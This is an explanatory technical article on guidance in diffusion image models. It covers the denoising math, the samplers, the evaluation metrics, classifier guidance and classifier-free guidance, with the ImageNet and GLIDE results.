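# Guidance in diffusion models: from class labels to human preferences

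## How a diffusion model turns noise into an image

A diffusion model is a generative model, a program that learns from examples and then produces new ones like them. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps until an image, a video clip or a piece of audio remains. Researchers borrowed the idea from the physics of diffusion in 2015, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion later brought it to a wide public. Guidance changes each step to push the half-finished output toward something the user wants, which may be a match to a class label such as "malamute", a match to a text prompt, or a high score from a second network trained on people's choices between images.

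Most of what follows concerns whether people really prefer images with higher scores. Posing that question properly requires some technical concepts, nearly all of which already appear in a diffusion model without guidance.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Training starts by spoiling good images. Take a clean image x_0 and mix it with noise:

x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise, a separate draw from a bell curve for every pixel value, and t is the noise level. The number α_t sets how much of the picture survives and σ_t how much noise goes in. As t climbs from 0 to its maximum T, α_t falls from 1 toward 0 and σ_t rises toward 1, with α_t² + σ_t² = 1 throughout. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the paper that first got high-quality images out of the method, used T = 1000. With their settings x_T keeps about 0.6 percent of the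 original's amplitude, so for practical purposes it is pure noise. (The letter α changes meaning from paper to paper. The usage here follows Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*; the 2020 paper writes √ᾱ_t for the same quantity.)

The network receives x_t and t and predicts the noise. Each training step draws an image, a noise level and some noise, mixes them, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², where ε_θ is the network's prediction. Ho and colleagues derived this loss from a bound on the likelihood of the data, then dropped the bound's weighting of the different noise levels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, the weighted version reached an FID of 13.51 and the unweighted one 3.17 (FID is an error measure, defined below; lower is better). Dropping the weighting puts less emphasis on nearly clean images,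 so training focuses more on the harder, noisier ones.

### The score and the predicted clean image

A guess at the noise is worth more than it seems, because it also gives the score. The score is the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy sample, ∇ log p(x_t): the direction in which a small change to x_t raises its probability fastest. Nobody can write down p(x_t) for photographs. But for a known x_0, the noisy x_t follows a bell curve centered on α_t x_0, and the gradient of its log-probability is −(x_t − α_t x_0)/σ_t², which equals −ε/σ_t. When x_0 is unknown, the score is the average of that quantity over all the clean images that could have produced x_t. A network that minimizes squared error learns exactly this sort of average. So

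∇ log p(x_t) ≈ −ε_θ(x_t, t) / σ_t

*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) uses this identity to steer a sampler. Every method of guidance relies on it in some form, because it lets one treat the model's output as a gradient and add other gradients to it. The identity is only approximate, however, and Ho and Salimans point out that an unconstrained network's output need not be the gradient of any function.

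The same guess gives a picture of where the process is heading. Put ε_θ in place of ε in the mixing formula and solve for x_0:

x̂_0 = (x_t − σ_t ε_θ(x_t, t)) / α_t

The predicted clean image, also called the posterior mean, is an average over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy image x_t, each weighted by how plausible it is given x_t. At the highest noise levels, x_t carries almost no information, so the average covers nearly the whole dataset and looks like a very blurry image, as Dieleman (2023) explains in *The geometry of diffusion guidance*. The prediction sharpens as the noise decreases.

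For example, in a toy dataset, every image is a single pixel, and half the images are black (−1) and half are white (+1). Bayes' rule then gives the predicted clean pixel as x̂_0 = tanh(α_t x_t / σ_t²). If the noisy pixel x_t is 0.5 and there is little noise (α_t = 0.9), the prediction is 0.98, which is almost pure white. With much more noise (α_t = 0.1), the prediction for the same x_t is 0.05, which is middle gray. The dataset has no gray pixels, so at high noise the predicted clean image can be one that never occurs in the data.

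### One denoising step, two ways

Sampling starts from pure noise x_T and repeats one operation: predict the noise, compute x̂_0, and put slightly less noise back than there was before. It would be tempting to skip all this and jump straight to x̂_0, but from pure noise that would only give the blurry average. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, wrote the step in a form that covers both of the standard samplers:

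x_{t−1} = α_{t−1} x̂_0 + √(σ_{t−1}² − s_t²) ε_θ(x_t, t) + s_t z

Here z is fresh random noise, and s_t sets how much of it the sampler adds. Setting s_t = 0 gives the deterministic sampler, DDIM, which adds back only the noise the network estimated from x_t. Setting s_t = (σ_{t−1}/σ_t) √(1 − α_t²/α_{t−1}²) gives the stochastic sampler, DDPM, which replaces part of that estimated noise with fresh noise. Both samplers use the same trained network.

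Suppose the earlier pixel has a value of 0.5 at α_t = 0.6, and the sampler steps to α_{t−1} = 0.8 (a far bigger jump than a real sampler would take). The predicted clean pixel is 0.44 and the predicted noise is 0.30. The deterministic sampler moves to 0.8 × 0.44 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.53. The stochastic sampler moves to 0.45 plus fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.50, so about one time in five the new value is below zero, on the black side.

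With small steps and an exact score, the deterministic sampler always ends at white from this starting point, while the stochastic one ends at black about 28 percent of the time. Yet over many draws of the initial noise, both produce half black pixels and half white. In general, the two samplers give the same distribution of images when there is no guidance. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) proves this for every noise level along the way as well as for the finished output. The proof does not cover the path of any single sample, a distinction that *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) explains.

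The deterministic and stochastic samplers are equivalent only if the deterministic equation is well-posed, which the literature often assumes without checking, according to *Mimicking diffusion processes with differential equations* (2026). Real samplers also use an approximate score and finite steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that these two sources of error affect the two samplers differently, which makes the choice of sampler a modeling decision. People usually choose the deterministic sampler for speed. Song and colleagues got good images 10 to 50 times faster than with DDPM, and Dhariwal and Nichol switched to DDIM whenever they sampled in fewer than 50 steps. The equivalence also requires the true score of the noisy data, so it is no longer guaranteed under guidance, which deliberately changes the score.

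Flow-matching models predict a velocity instead of the noise. This velocity is the average direction of travel of the samples that pass through x_t. *Conditional Flow Models for Offline Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how these models also allow a deterministic sampler and a stochastic one with the same distribution at each noise level. Latent diffusion models run the whole procedure on a compressed code instead of on pixels. An encoder network makes this code from the image, and a decoder turns the finished code back into pixels.

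### How a label or prompt enters the network

The model described so far produces a random image from its training distribution. To generate a particular kind of image, we give the network an extra input c, the condition, so its noise prediction becomes ε_θ(x_t, t, c). Ho and Salimans describe this as the only modification to the model. The network trains on images paired with labels or captions, using the same squared error as before, and learns the average noise among images with that label. Its output therefore approximates the score of p(x_t | c) instead of p(x_t). In the pixel example, the label "white" would move the predicted clean pixel to 1 at every noise level, because only one clean image remains possible.

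The network first converts c into a list of numbers called an embedding. In Dhariwal and Nichol's model, a linear layer turns the embeddings of the class and the noise level into a scale y_s and a shift y_b, and each block of the network applies them to its normalized internal values h: y_s · GroupNorm(h) + y_b. This gave a better FID on ImageNet (a large collection of labeled photographs) than simply adding the embeddings, 13.06 against 15.08. For text, a separate language network encodes the prompt, and the image network typically uses the result through cross-attention layers, which let each part of the picture depend on different words.

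### Four ways to grade the output

The figures in this literature come mostly from four automatic metrics, and each has a blind spot.

The Inception Score (IS) passes every generated image through Inception-V3, an image classifier. Higher scores are better, and they result when individual images are classified confidently and the classes are spread evenly across the whole batch. The score is the exponential of the average KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the class probabilities for each image and those for the batch. The calculation doesn't use real images or measure variety within a class, so a model that has memorized a small subset of the data can still get a high score.

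Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, does use real images. It takes internal features from the same classifier for a batch of real and a batch of generated images, summarizes each batch by its mean μ and covariance Σ, and computes

FID = ‖μ_1 − μ_2‖² + Tr(Σ_1 + Σ_2 − 2(Σ_1 Σ_2)^{1/2})

A lower FID is better. Dhariwal and Nichol made FID their default metric because it responds to both quality and diversity, but the score alone does not show which of the two has changed. It also depends on the reference images. Ho and colleagues reported an FID of 3.17 against the training images, but the same model got 5.24 against the test images.

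Precision and recall measure realism and variety separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside the region of feature space that real images occupy, and recall is the share of real images that fall inside the region occupied by generated ones. A model that generated the same realistic image every time would have perfect precision but almost no recall. Recall can still be high when many of the generated images are poor, provided the output is varied enough.

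None of the four metrics measures whether an image matches its prompt. If the prompt is "dog" and the model produces a realistic cat, the error does not worsen the scores as long as the batch as a whole has the right mix of images. Dhariwal and Nichol thought the metrics tracked human judgment well in practice but were "not a perfect proxy" for quality.

### Why plain samples were not good enough

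Without guidance, Dhariwal and Nichol's class-conditional diffusion model reached an FID of 10.94 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, with precision of 0.69 and recall of 0.63. BigGAN-deep, the leading rival from an older family of generators called generative adversarial networks (GANs), had an FID of 6.95, precision of 0.87 and recall of 0.28. The diffusion model covered much more of the variety in the data, but too many of its images were poor.

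Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, later reproduced the problem with a small conditional model trained on a two-dimensional dataset shaped like a branching fractal. When they sampled from it without guidance, many of the points landed well outside the shape, the equivalent of broken, unrealistic pictures from an image model. Their explanation starts with the training loss, which heavily penalizes a model for leaving out any part of the data, including rare regions with too few examples to learn from. As a result, the model spreads probability too widely. Errors can also compound, because the network trains only on genuine images with noise added, and a sampler that has drifted off course gives it inputs unlike any in its training.

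In GANs such as BigGAN, drawing the input noise from a narrower range, called truncation, improves individual images but reduces variety. Language models have a similar control in their temperature setting. Dhariwal and Nichol tried two ways of applying a temperature τ below 1 to a diffusion model. One multiplied the fresh noise at each step by τ, and the other divided the predicted noise by τ, which scales up the whole score. Neither substantially improved the samples. Low temperatures gave both low precision and low recall, so the model was not concentrating on typical images, and the samples at τ = 0.98 are already smooth and blurry. Karras and colleagues report that scaling the score oversimplifies detail and makes texture monotone.

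Why should such a natural idea fail? A short calculation suggests part of the answer. Suppose the data follow a bell curve with variance v and the aim is to shrink it to v/k. The correct multiplier for the score at noise level t is then

(α_t² v + σ_t²) / (α_t² v/k + σ_t²)

which is k for a clean image and falls to 1 at pure noise. A constant multiplier of k therefore pushes too hard early in sampling, just when the predicted clean image is a blurry average. Real images are not a bell curve, so this can only be suggestive, but recent methods make corrections of this type. *Temporal Score Rescaling for Temperature Sampling in Diffusion and Flow Models* (2025) varies the multiplier over time, with the aim of narrowing each cluster of the data without dropping any. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) scales the score and also queries the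 network at a shifted noise level.

Even a perfect method for finding the most probable images under a diffusion model would not find the best ones. *Devil is in the Details* (2025) cites a finding that the regions of highest density contain cartoon-like or blurry pictures. The paper's method scales the score by amounts that vary over time and across the image, and it can add detail as well as remove it.

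These repairs did not exist in 2021. Dhariwal and Nichol's model had good coverage but produced too many incoherent pictures, and both of the obvious ways to trade coverage for coherence made the pictures blurry.

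## Classifier guidance

Dhariwal and Nichol got the trade-off they wanted between quality and variety by adding a second network, an image classifier, to the sampler. At every denoising step, they computed which small change to the noisy image would most increase the classifier's probability for the wanted label, and moved the image in that direction. The 2015 paper that introduced diffusion models had already shown how to do this, and *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* had used it to make CIFAR-10 images of a chosen class. Dhariwal and Nichol found, on the much harder ImageNet, that they could control the trade-off by changing the size of the move, which they had failed to do by changing the temperature.

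### Bayes' rule, applied to the score

Write y for the wanted label. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a noisy image given its label:

p(x_t | y) = p(x_t) p(y | x_t) / p(y)

Now take the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to x_t. The term p(y) does not depend on the image, so it drops out:

∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

An unconditional diffusion model supplies the first term on the right. The second term is the gradient of a classifier's log-probability, which backpropagation can compute for any neural network classifier. A diffusion model trained without labels can therefore generate images of a chosen class if someone trains a classifier to guide it.

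We can check this with the black-and-white pixel from earlier, whose ideal classifier has a formula: p(white | x_t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2α_t x_t / σ_t²)). At x_t = 0.5 and α_t = 0.6, the unconditional score is −0.37, which pulls the pixel back toward gray. The classifier gives white a probability of 0.72, and the gradient of its logarithm is 0.53. Adding this gradient to the unconditional score gives 0.16, exactly the score for a dataset that contains only white pixels.

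In this example the gradient equals (2α_t / σ_t²)(1 − p(white | x_t)). The first factor is small at high noise, so at α_t = 0.1 the same pixel value gives a gradient of only 0.10. The second factor shrinks the gradient as the classifier's probability for the label approaches 1.

### Shifting each denoising step

The stochastic sampler works with a distribution for the next image, so the label has to enter there. The exact rule is

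p(x_{t−1} | x_t, y) ∝ p(x_{t−1} | x_t) p(y | x_{t−1})

This again follows from Bayes' rule, together with the fact that the noise added to x_{t−1} to produce x_t does not depend on the label y. Once x_{t−1} is known, x_t therefore provides no further information about y.

Sampling from that product exactly is intractable, so Dhariwal and Nichol approximate it. The diffusion model's own step is a bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ. If the steps are small, this curve is very narrow, and across its width log p(y | x) is close to a straight line with slope g, the gradient at μ. Adding that line to the logarithm of the bell curve gives

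−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) + (x − μ)ᵀ g = −½ (x − μ − Σg)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ − Σg) + constant

The right-hand side is another bell curve of the same shape, with its center at μ + Σg. The classifier therefore only moves the mean. With a scale factor s on the gradient, the whole algorithm is:

1. Draw x_T from pure noise.
2. Run the diffusion model on x_t to get μ and Σ.
3. Run the classifier on x_t and backpropagate to get ∇ log p(y | x_t).
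4. Draw x_{t−1} from a bell curve with mean μ + sΣ∇ log p(y | x_t) and covariance Σ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until t reaches 0.

(The derivation takes the gradient at μ and the algorithm takes it at x_t. With small steps the two points nearly coincide.)

The approximation needs small steps. In the pixel example, the single large step from α_t = 0.6 to 0.8 had a mean of 0.45 and a variance of about 0.25. Guidance at s = 1 moves the mean by 0.25 × 0.53 = 0.13, to 0.58. The exact mean for a white pixel is 0.76, so the approximation produces less than half of the correct shift.

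The shifted mean makes no sense for the deterministic sampler, which draws nothing at random. There, Dhariwal and Nichol change the noise prediction instead:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) − s σ_t ∇ log p(y | x_t)

DDIM then runs as usual with ε̂ in place of ε_θ. Here ε̂ is the sum of the two scores, rewritten as a noise prediction.

### Why the classifier has to see noise

The derivation requires p(y | x_t), the probability of a label given a noisy image. A standard classifier is trained on clean images to estimate p(y | x_0), and most images in a sampling run look nothing like its training data.

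In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small classifier to detect the label "female" in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained one copy on clean images and the other on images at every noise level. The accuracy of the copy trained on clean images fell to random guessing before a quarter of the noising steps had passed. Its gradients also changed sharply between neighboring noise levels, so successive nudges could point in quite different directions.

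One workaround is to give the classifier the predicted clean image x̂_0 instead of x_t. Vaeth and colleagues found that this restored high accuracy and made the gradients much steadier, though still not as steady as those of the noise-trained copy. A running average of the gradient over many steps closed the remaining gap, mainly at lower noise levels. This workaround also takes far more memory, because the gradient has to pass back through the diffusion model. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) gives another reason to prefer noise training. It proves that guidance from a network without such training is more sensitive to adversarial gradients, which change the network's output without meaningfully changing the image.

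Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on images noised by the same process as their diffusion model's training images. The classifier used the downsampling half of the diffusion network's architecture, and they trained it with random crops to reduce overfitting. At 256 × 256 pixels, it had 54 million parameters, compared with the diffusion model's 554 million, and took about 5 percent of the total training compute. The main drawback is the inconvenience of training a new classifier for each new set of labels or noising process.

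### Turning up the scale

If Bayes' rule is right, s should be 1. Dhariwal and Nichol found in their first experiments that they needed more, and they justified it with a short identity:

s ∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(y | x)^s

Multiplying the gradient by s is the same as raising the classifier's probability to the power s. The sampler then targets a distribution proportional to p(x) p(y | x)^s, which tilts the base distribution toward images to which the classifier assigns a high class probability. Suppose one image has a class probability of 0.9 and another 0.5. The classifier term favors the first by a factor of 1.8 at s = 1 and by 1.8^10, or about 357, at s = 10. This equivalence applies to one noise level at a time, so it doesn't by itself show that the finished images follow the tilted distribution.

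Unlike the failed temperature methods, which scaled the whole score, this scales only the part that depends on the label.

The same recipe works on a model that already takes the label as an input. Such a model supplies ∇ log p(x_t | y), which already contains one copy of the classifier gradient, so adding s more gives

∇ log p(x_t) + (1 + s) ∇ log p(y | x_t)

Let γ be the guidance scale, with γ = 1 meaning plain conditional sampling. A classifier scale of s then corresponds to γ = s if the base model is unconditional and γ = 1 + s if it is conditional. Papers often report s without converting it to γ, which makes their numbers hard to compare.

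### What it did on ImageNet

Dhariwal and Nichol tested both kinds of base model on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels:

| Base model | s | γ | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | none | 0 | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | none | 1 | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
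| Conditional | 1 | 2 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Conditional | 10 | 11 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

As the guidance scale s increases, the conditional model's precision rises and its recall falls to about half its initial value, while FID is best at an intermediate scale. At s = 1, the model reached an FID of 4.59, clearly better than BigGAN-deep's 6.95, with nearly twice the recall.

Classifier guidance did not beat GANs on every measure. In a separate comparison at 128 × 128 pixels, it gave a better trade-off between FID and Inception Score than BigGAN-deep's truncation at every point, but a better trade-off between precision and recall only up to a certain precision, which it could not exceed.

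No single guidance scale is best in every setting. With 250 sampling steps, Dhariwal and Nichol settled on a scale of 0.5 at 128 × 128 pixels, 1 at 256 × 256 and 4 at 512 × 512. With 25 DDIM steps, they used 1.25, 2.5 and 9. When they kept the starting noise fixed and raised the scale from 0 to 5.5, some images changed drastically and others hardly at all, which is roughly what would happen if guidance weakened as the classifier became more confident.

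### The odd result at s = 1

In theory, guiding an unconditional model at s = 1, as in the second row of the table, is exact conditional sampling. If the labels are drawn in their natural proportions, guidance should leave the overall distribution of samples unchanged, because averaging p(x | y) over the labels gives back p(x). Instead, FID worsened from 26.21 to 33.03. The unguided conditional model, which has the same target distribution, scored 10.94. Some of that gap may be because the unconditional model is weaker to begin with, but this cannot explain why adding the classifier worsened FID.

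Dhariwal and Nichol report that the classifier assigned probabilities of around 50 percent to the intended classes, but the guided images did not look like those classes when inspected. With a thousand classes, 50 percent is about 500 times the base rate, so the guidance had largely worked by the classifier's measure.

The remedy was to multiply the same classifier's gradient by a larger scale factor, s. At s = 10, the classifier's probabilities for the intended classes rose to nearly 100 percent, FID fell to 12.00, and samples for the class "Pembroke Welsh corgi" looked much more like corgis.

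### Is the sampler fooling the classifier?

An adversarial example is an image with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. The standard way to make one is to follow the classifier's gradient with respect to the image. Classifier guidance also follows this kind of gradient, about 250 times per image.

Classifier guidance could be raising the classifier's probability with patterns that mean nothing to people. Ho and Salimans added that FID and Inception Score both rely on Inception-V3, which is also a classifier, so the same patterns may fool it and improve the metrics without improving the pictures. Dhariwal and Nichol claimed that they could raise the guidance scale tenfold "without obtaining adversarial examples", but the numbers in their table can't confirm this if the metrics themselves are in doubt.

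Classifier guidance uses a classifier's gradients, but training doesn't directly constrain them. Classifiers normally train on cross-entropy, a loss that depends only on the probabilities they output. An earlier proof showed that one can change a classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy, and *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) extends this proof to noisy images.

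Kawar and colleagues also tried to fix this. During training, they attacked each noisy image until the classifier got it wrong, then trained the classifier on the attacked image with the correct label. On ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, guidance from this hardened classifier gave an FID of 2.85, against 2.97 for the ordinary one. Precision rose from 0.78 to 0.82 and recall fell from 0.59 to 0.56. These changes are small and look much like the effect of a slightly higher guidance scale. A survey provides better evidence, because images that fool Inception-V3 need not fool people. Shown pairs of images with the same label and starting noise, people clearly preferred the ones from the hardened classifier. Guidance from the ordinary classifier had evidently left room for visible improvement. But the survey did not compare guided images with unguided ones, so it doesn't show that ordinary guidance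 works only by fooling classifiers.

Researchers have used diffusion models to remove adversarial patterns from images, which is another reason to expect the diffusion model to resist such patterns during guidance. *DiG-IN* (2023) reports that when a classifier drives changes to a diffusion model's inputs, the resulting changes are generally meaningful rather than adversarial. Making small random alterations to the image before passing it to the classifier helped further. This observation comes from a related method and no failure rate was measured, but it is consistent with the corgi example.

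### A gradient can be too weak, or simply wrong

Newer work separates two faults that the word "fooling" runs together.

In *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, Zhao and Schwing (2025) changed only the classifier, keeping the diffusion model and the starting noise fixed. Their simplest dataset had two narrow clusters of numbers, around −1 and +1. At a guidance scale of 1, a weak linear classifier sent a sizable share of the samples for one class to the other cluster. Larger scales pushed the samples away from the decision boundary, where the classifier is undecided. On a harder two-dimensional dataset, a linear classifier at scale 1 again put many points in the wrong class because its signal was too weak. Scales of 5 or 400, depending on how entangled the classes were, put most points in the right class but left some outliers far from any real data.

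This plausibly explains the odd ImageNet result. If the classifier's gradient points in roughly the right direction but is too small, multiplying it by 10 is a crude but effective correction. This scaling would also explain some of the lost variety, since images near the boundary between classes are lost first.

Zhao and Schwing found that a conditional diffusion model and an unconditional one with a classifier behave differently even at scale 1. The derivation assumes that the noising process ignores the label, which is true by design, so the differences must come from imperfect networks and the approximate sampling step. Zhao and Schwing seem mistaken in attributing them to the assumption instead.

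*Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) shows that an almost perfect classifier can still have a gradient that points the wrong way. Its example classifier multiplies the true probability of a label by 1 + sin(n x_1)/n, where x_1 is one coordinate of the image. As n grows, the ripple gets shallower but also faster, so the probabilities converge to the true ones but their gradients do not. In a 50-dimensional test, raising n from 10 to 1000 cut the KL divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the mean squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.343. With a slightly taller ripple, the KL divergence still fell, but the gradient error rose from about 4 to about 300.

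Increasing the guidance scale can't correct this kind of fault, because it multiplies the wrong part of the gradient along with the right part. The squared error grows with the square of the scale.

The positive result in the same paper is that smoothness rules such ripples out. Suppose the classifier's log-probability has first and second derivatives within the same limits as those of the true one, and its average KL divergence from the truth is at most ε². Then, up to logarithmic factors,

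mean squared gradient error ≲ d ε / (σ_t² P(y))

where d is the number of dimensions and P(y) is how common the label is. Sahu and colleagues also prove that the dependence on ε cannot be improved. To halve the bound on the gradient error, one has to cut the KL divergence to a quarter.

This theorem probably doesn't provide a guarantee for ImageNet, because it requires ε to be below P(y)/√2. For a label that covers one image in a thousand, the KL divergence would have to be under half a millionth of a nat, which no real ImageNet classifier is likely to reach. Sahu and colleagues also note that some of their smoothness conditions may fail for typical deep networks.

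The practical lesson is better supported than the bound. Two classifiers trained on noisy handwritten digits differed only in their activation functions, which were smooth in one and had kinks in the other. Their accuracy was nearly the same, 0.867 and 0.861, and so was their loss. Yet the smooth classifier was the better guide, as measured by how often a separate classifier trained on clean digits recognized the results. Because this measure relies on another network rather than a person, the earlier concern about transfer isn't fully resolved, but accuracy is still clearly the wrong way to choose a classifier for guidance.

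Classifier guidance requires labeled data, which Dhariwal and Nichol named as a limitation. They suggested replacing class labels with text by guiding with a version of CLIP, a network that matches images to captions, trained on noisy images. Mathematically, any differentiable scoring function can replace the classifier, including a reward learned from human choices. Ho and Salimans instead removed the second network and used the diffusion model itself to supply the classifier's gradient.

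## Classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance steers sampling using only the diffusion model. Ho and Salimans train one network to predict the noise both with the label and without it. At each sampling step, they take the difference between the two predictions, which is the part that depends on the label, and amplify it. They first presented the method at a workshop in 2021. Within a year, the best-known text-to-image systems of the time (DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion and Imagen) all used it.

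### Training with some labels missing

The only change to training is that, before each step, the label c is replaced with an empty value ∅ with some probability, such as 10 percent. When the label is missing, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average noise over all classes, so ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) approximates the unconditional score. We write ε_uncond for this prediction and ε_cond for the prediction with the label.

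Two separate networks would also work, but Ho and Salimans preferred a single network because it is simpler and adds no parameters. They tried dropping the label 10, 20 and 50 percent of the time. The first two rates did about equally well, while 50 percent gave a consistently worse trade-off between FID and Inception Score, so the unconditional task seems to need only a small share of the network's capacity. Dieleman (2022), in *Guidance*, also recommends 10 to 20 percent and says this makes ordinary conditional sampling only negligibly worse in practice.

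### The sampling rule

At each step, the sampler runs the network twice on the same x_t and combines the results:

ε̂ = ε_uncond + γ(ε_cond − ε_uncond)

Sampling then continues as usual with ε̂ in place of ε_θ. Setting γ = 0 ignores the label, and γ = 1 gives plain conditional sampling. Values above 1 extrapolate past the conditional prediction. If the two predictions for a pixel are 0.3 without the label and 0.5 with it, γ = 7.5 gives 0.3 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.8.

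The predicted clean image follows the same rule, because it depends linearly on the predicted noise. In the earlier black-and-white example, the predicted clean pixel was 0.437 without a label and 1 with the label "white". At γ = 7.5 the guided prediction is 0.437 + 7.5 × 0.563 = 4.66, which exceeds the dataset's brightest value, 1 for white. Ho and Salimans noticed that their strongly guided images had saturated colors, roughly as one would expect when predictions overshoot like this.

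### The implicit classifier

The rule comes from using Bayes' rule in the opposite direction. Classifier guidance used a classifier to turn an unconditional model into a conditional one. Here the model supplies both scores, and we can solve for the classifier:

p(c | x_t) = p(x_t | c) p(c) / p(x_t)

Since p(c) does not depend on the image, the classifier is proportional to p(x_t | c) / p(x_t), the factor by which the label makes this noisy image more probable. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

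∇ log p(c | x_t) = ∇ log p(x_t | c) − ∇ log p(x_t) = −(ε_cond − ε_uncond) / σ_t

For the black-and-white pixel at α_t = 0.6, the two noise predictions are −0.125 and 0.297, so the right-hand side is 0.422 / 0.8 = 0.53. This matches the gradient of the ideal classifier in the previous section.

The last equality holds only for exact scores. A trained network's difference ε_cond − ε_uncond need not be the gradient of any classifier, or of any function. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, and the difference at (a, b) points in the direction (−b, a). Following it leads around a circle. If this were the gradient of a log-probability, the log-probability would rise all the way around and end up higher than it started at the same image, which is impossible. Training with squared error pushes the network toward true scores, but the network's design still allows a small circular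 component.

Ho and Salimans conclude that their sampler cannot be a gradient-based attack on an image classifier, which was the worry about Dhariwal and Nichol's method. Their argument is correct, but it relies on the network's errors. With perfect training, the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions would be exactly a classifier's gradient. Dieleman argues more convincingly that an ordinary classifier can take shortcuts and ignore most of the image, while a generative model has to account for all of it, so the direction it supplies should be more robust. *Generative Models* (2026) makes much the same argument.

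The theory does not guarantee that this classifier will be a useful guide. Ho and Salimans cite earlier work in which classifiers derived from generative models usually did worse than ordinary ones, so only experiments could show whether it worked.

### Better and worse on ImageNet

Ho and Salimans tested the method on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, with the label dropped 10 percent of the time:

| γ | FID | Inception Score |
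|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 53.71 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.11 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 170.1 |
| 5 | 26.22 | 260.2 |

A little guidance improves both metrics. After that, the Inception Score keeps rising, to almost five times its unguided value, while FID becomes far worse than with no guidance at all. (The text of the paper describes FID as decreasing over this range, but its tables show the opposite.)

The metrics disagree because they treat variety within a class differently. Real photographs of malamutes include dogs that are half hidden, badly lit or seen from behind. A classifier's predictions are less confident for such pictures, so removing them raises the Inception Score, but it also narrows the spread of the images, which FID penalizes. With one feature, for example, FID reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. A generator that matches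 the real mean but has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1 gets an FID of 0.25 instead of 0, even if every image is excellent.

FID can still improve at first if guidance removes more broken images than good unusual ones. At 128 × 128 pixels, where the unguided model was further from the data, FID fell from 7.27 to 2.43 at γ = 1.3, then rose with stronger guidance.

### From class labels to text prompts

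Training a classifier to predict prompts from noisy images is hard, because a prompt can be any sentence, while a class label is one of a thousand options. Classifier-free guidance needs no such classifier, and its empty value can be an empty caption. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned an already trained text-to-image model with 3.5 billion parameters, leaving 20 percent of the captions empty.

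GLIDE compared classifier-free guidance with guidance from CLIP, which Dhariwal and Nichol had suggested. CLIP has an image encoder f and a caption encoder g, trained on matching image-caption pairs so that f(x) · g(c) is large when caption c fits image x. CLIP guidance moves each denoising step along the gradient of this product, using a version of CLIP trained on noisy images.

By the automatic measure of prompt matching, CLIP guidance won easily. That measure was the CLIP score, the same kind of product computed by another CLIP model, and Nichol and colleagues suspected that the guidance was finding adversarial examples for it. So they asked people. Each judge saw two images and chose the more photorealistic one, or the one that better matched the caption, with ties counted as half a win for each side. Nichol and colleagues collected 1,000 comparisons for each question and converted the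 results to Elo scores, the rating system used in chess:

| Method | γ or CLIP scale | Photorealism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | none | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP guidance | 2.0 | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 3.0 | 82.7 | 110.9 |

These scores imply that classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance 71 percent of the time on photorealism and 62 percent on caption match. CLIP guidance would beat unguided sampling 69 percent of the time on caption match, so it did more than raise the CLIP score, but it would win only 52 percent of the time on photorealism. The CLIP score had wrongly ranked CLIP guidance above classifier-free guidance, and CLIP guidance optimizes something very similar to that score. Reward models have a more serious form of the same problem.

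In another set of human comparisons, a small GLIDE model with guidance also outperformed one nearly twelve times its size without guidance. The small model, with 300 million parameters, scored 28.2 on photorealism and 70.9 on caption match at γ = 4, while the full model scored −23.9 and −27.1.

People also preferred more guidance than was best for FID. GLIDE's FID was best at γ = 1.5, but Nichol and colleagues chose a scale of 3.0 based on human comparisons. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), which introduced DALL·E 2, warns that FID "is not always aligned with human judgment" and also relies on human comparisons.

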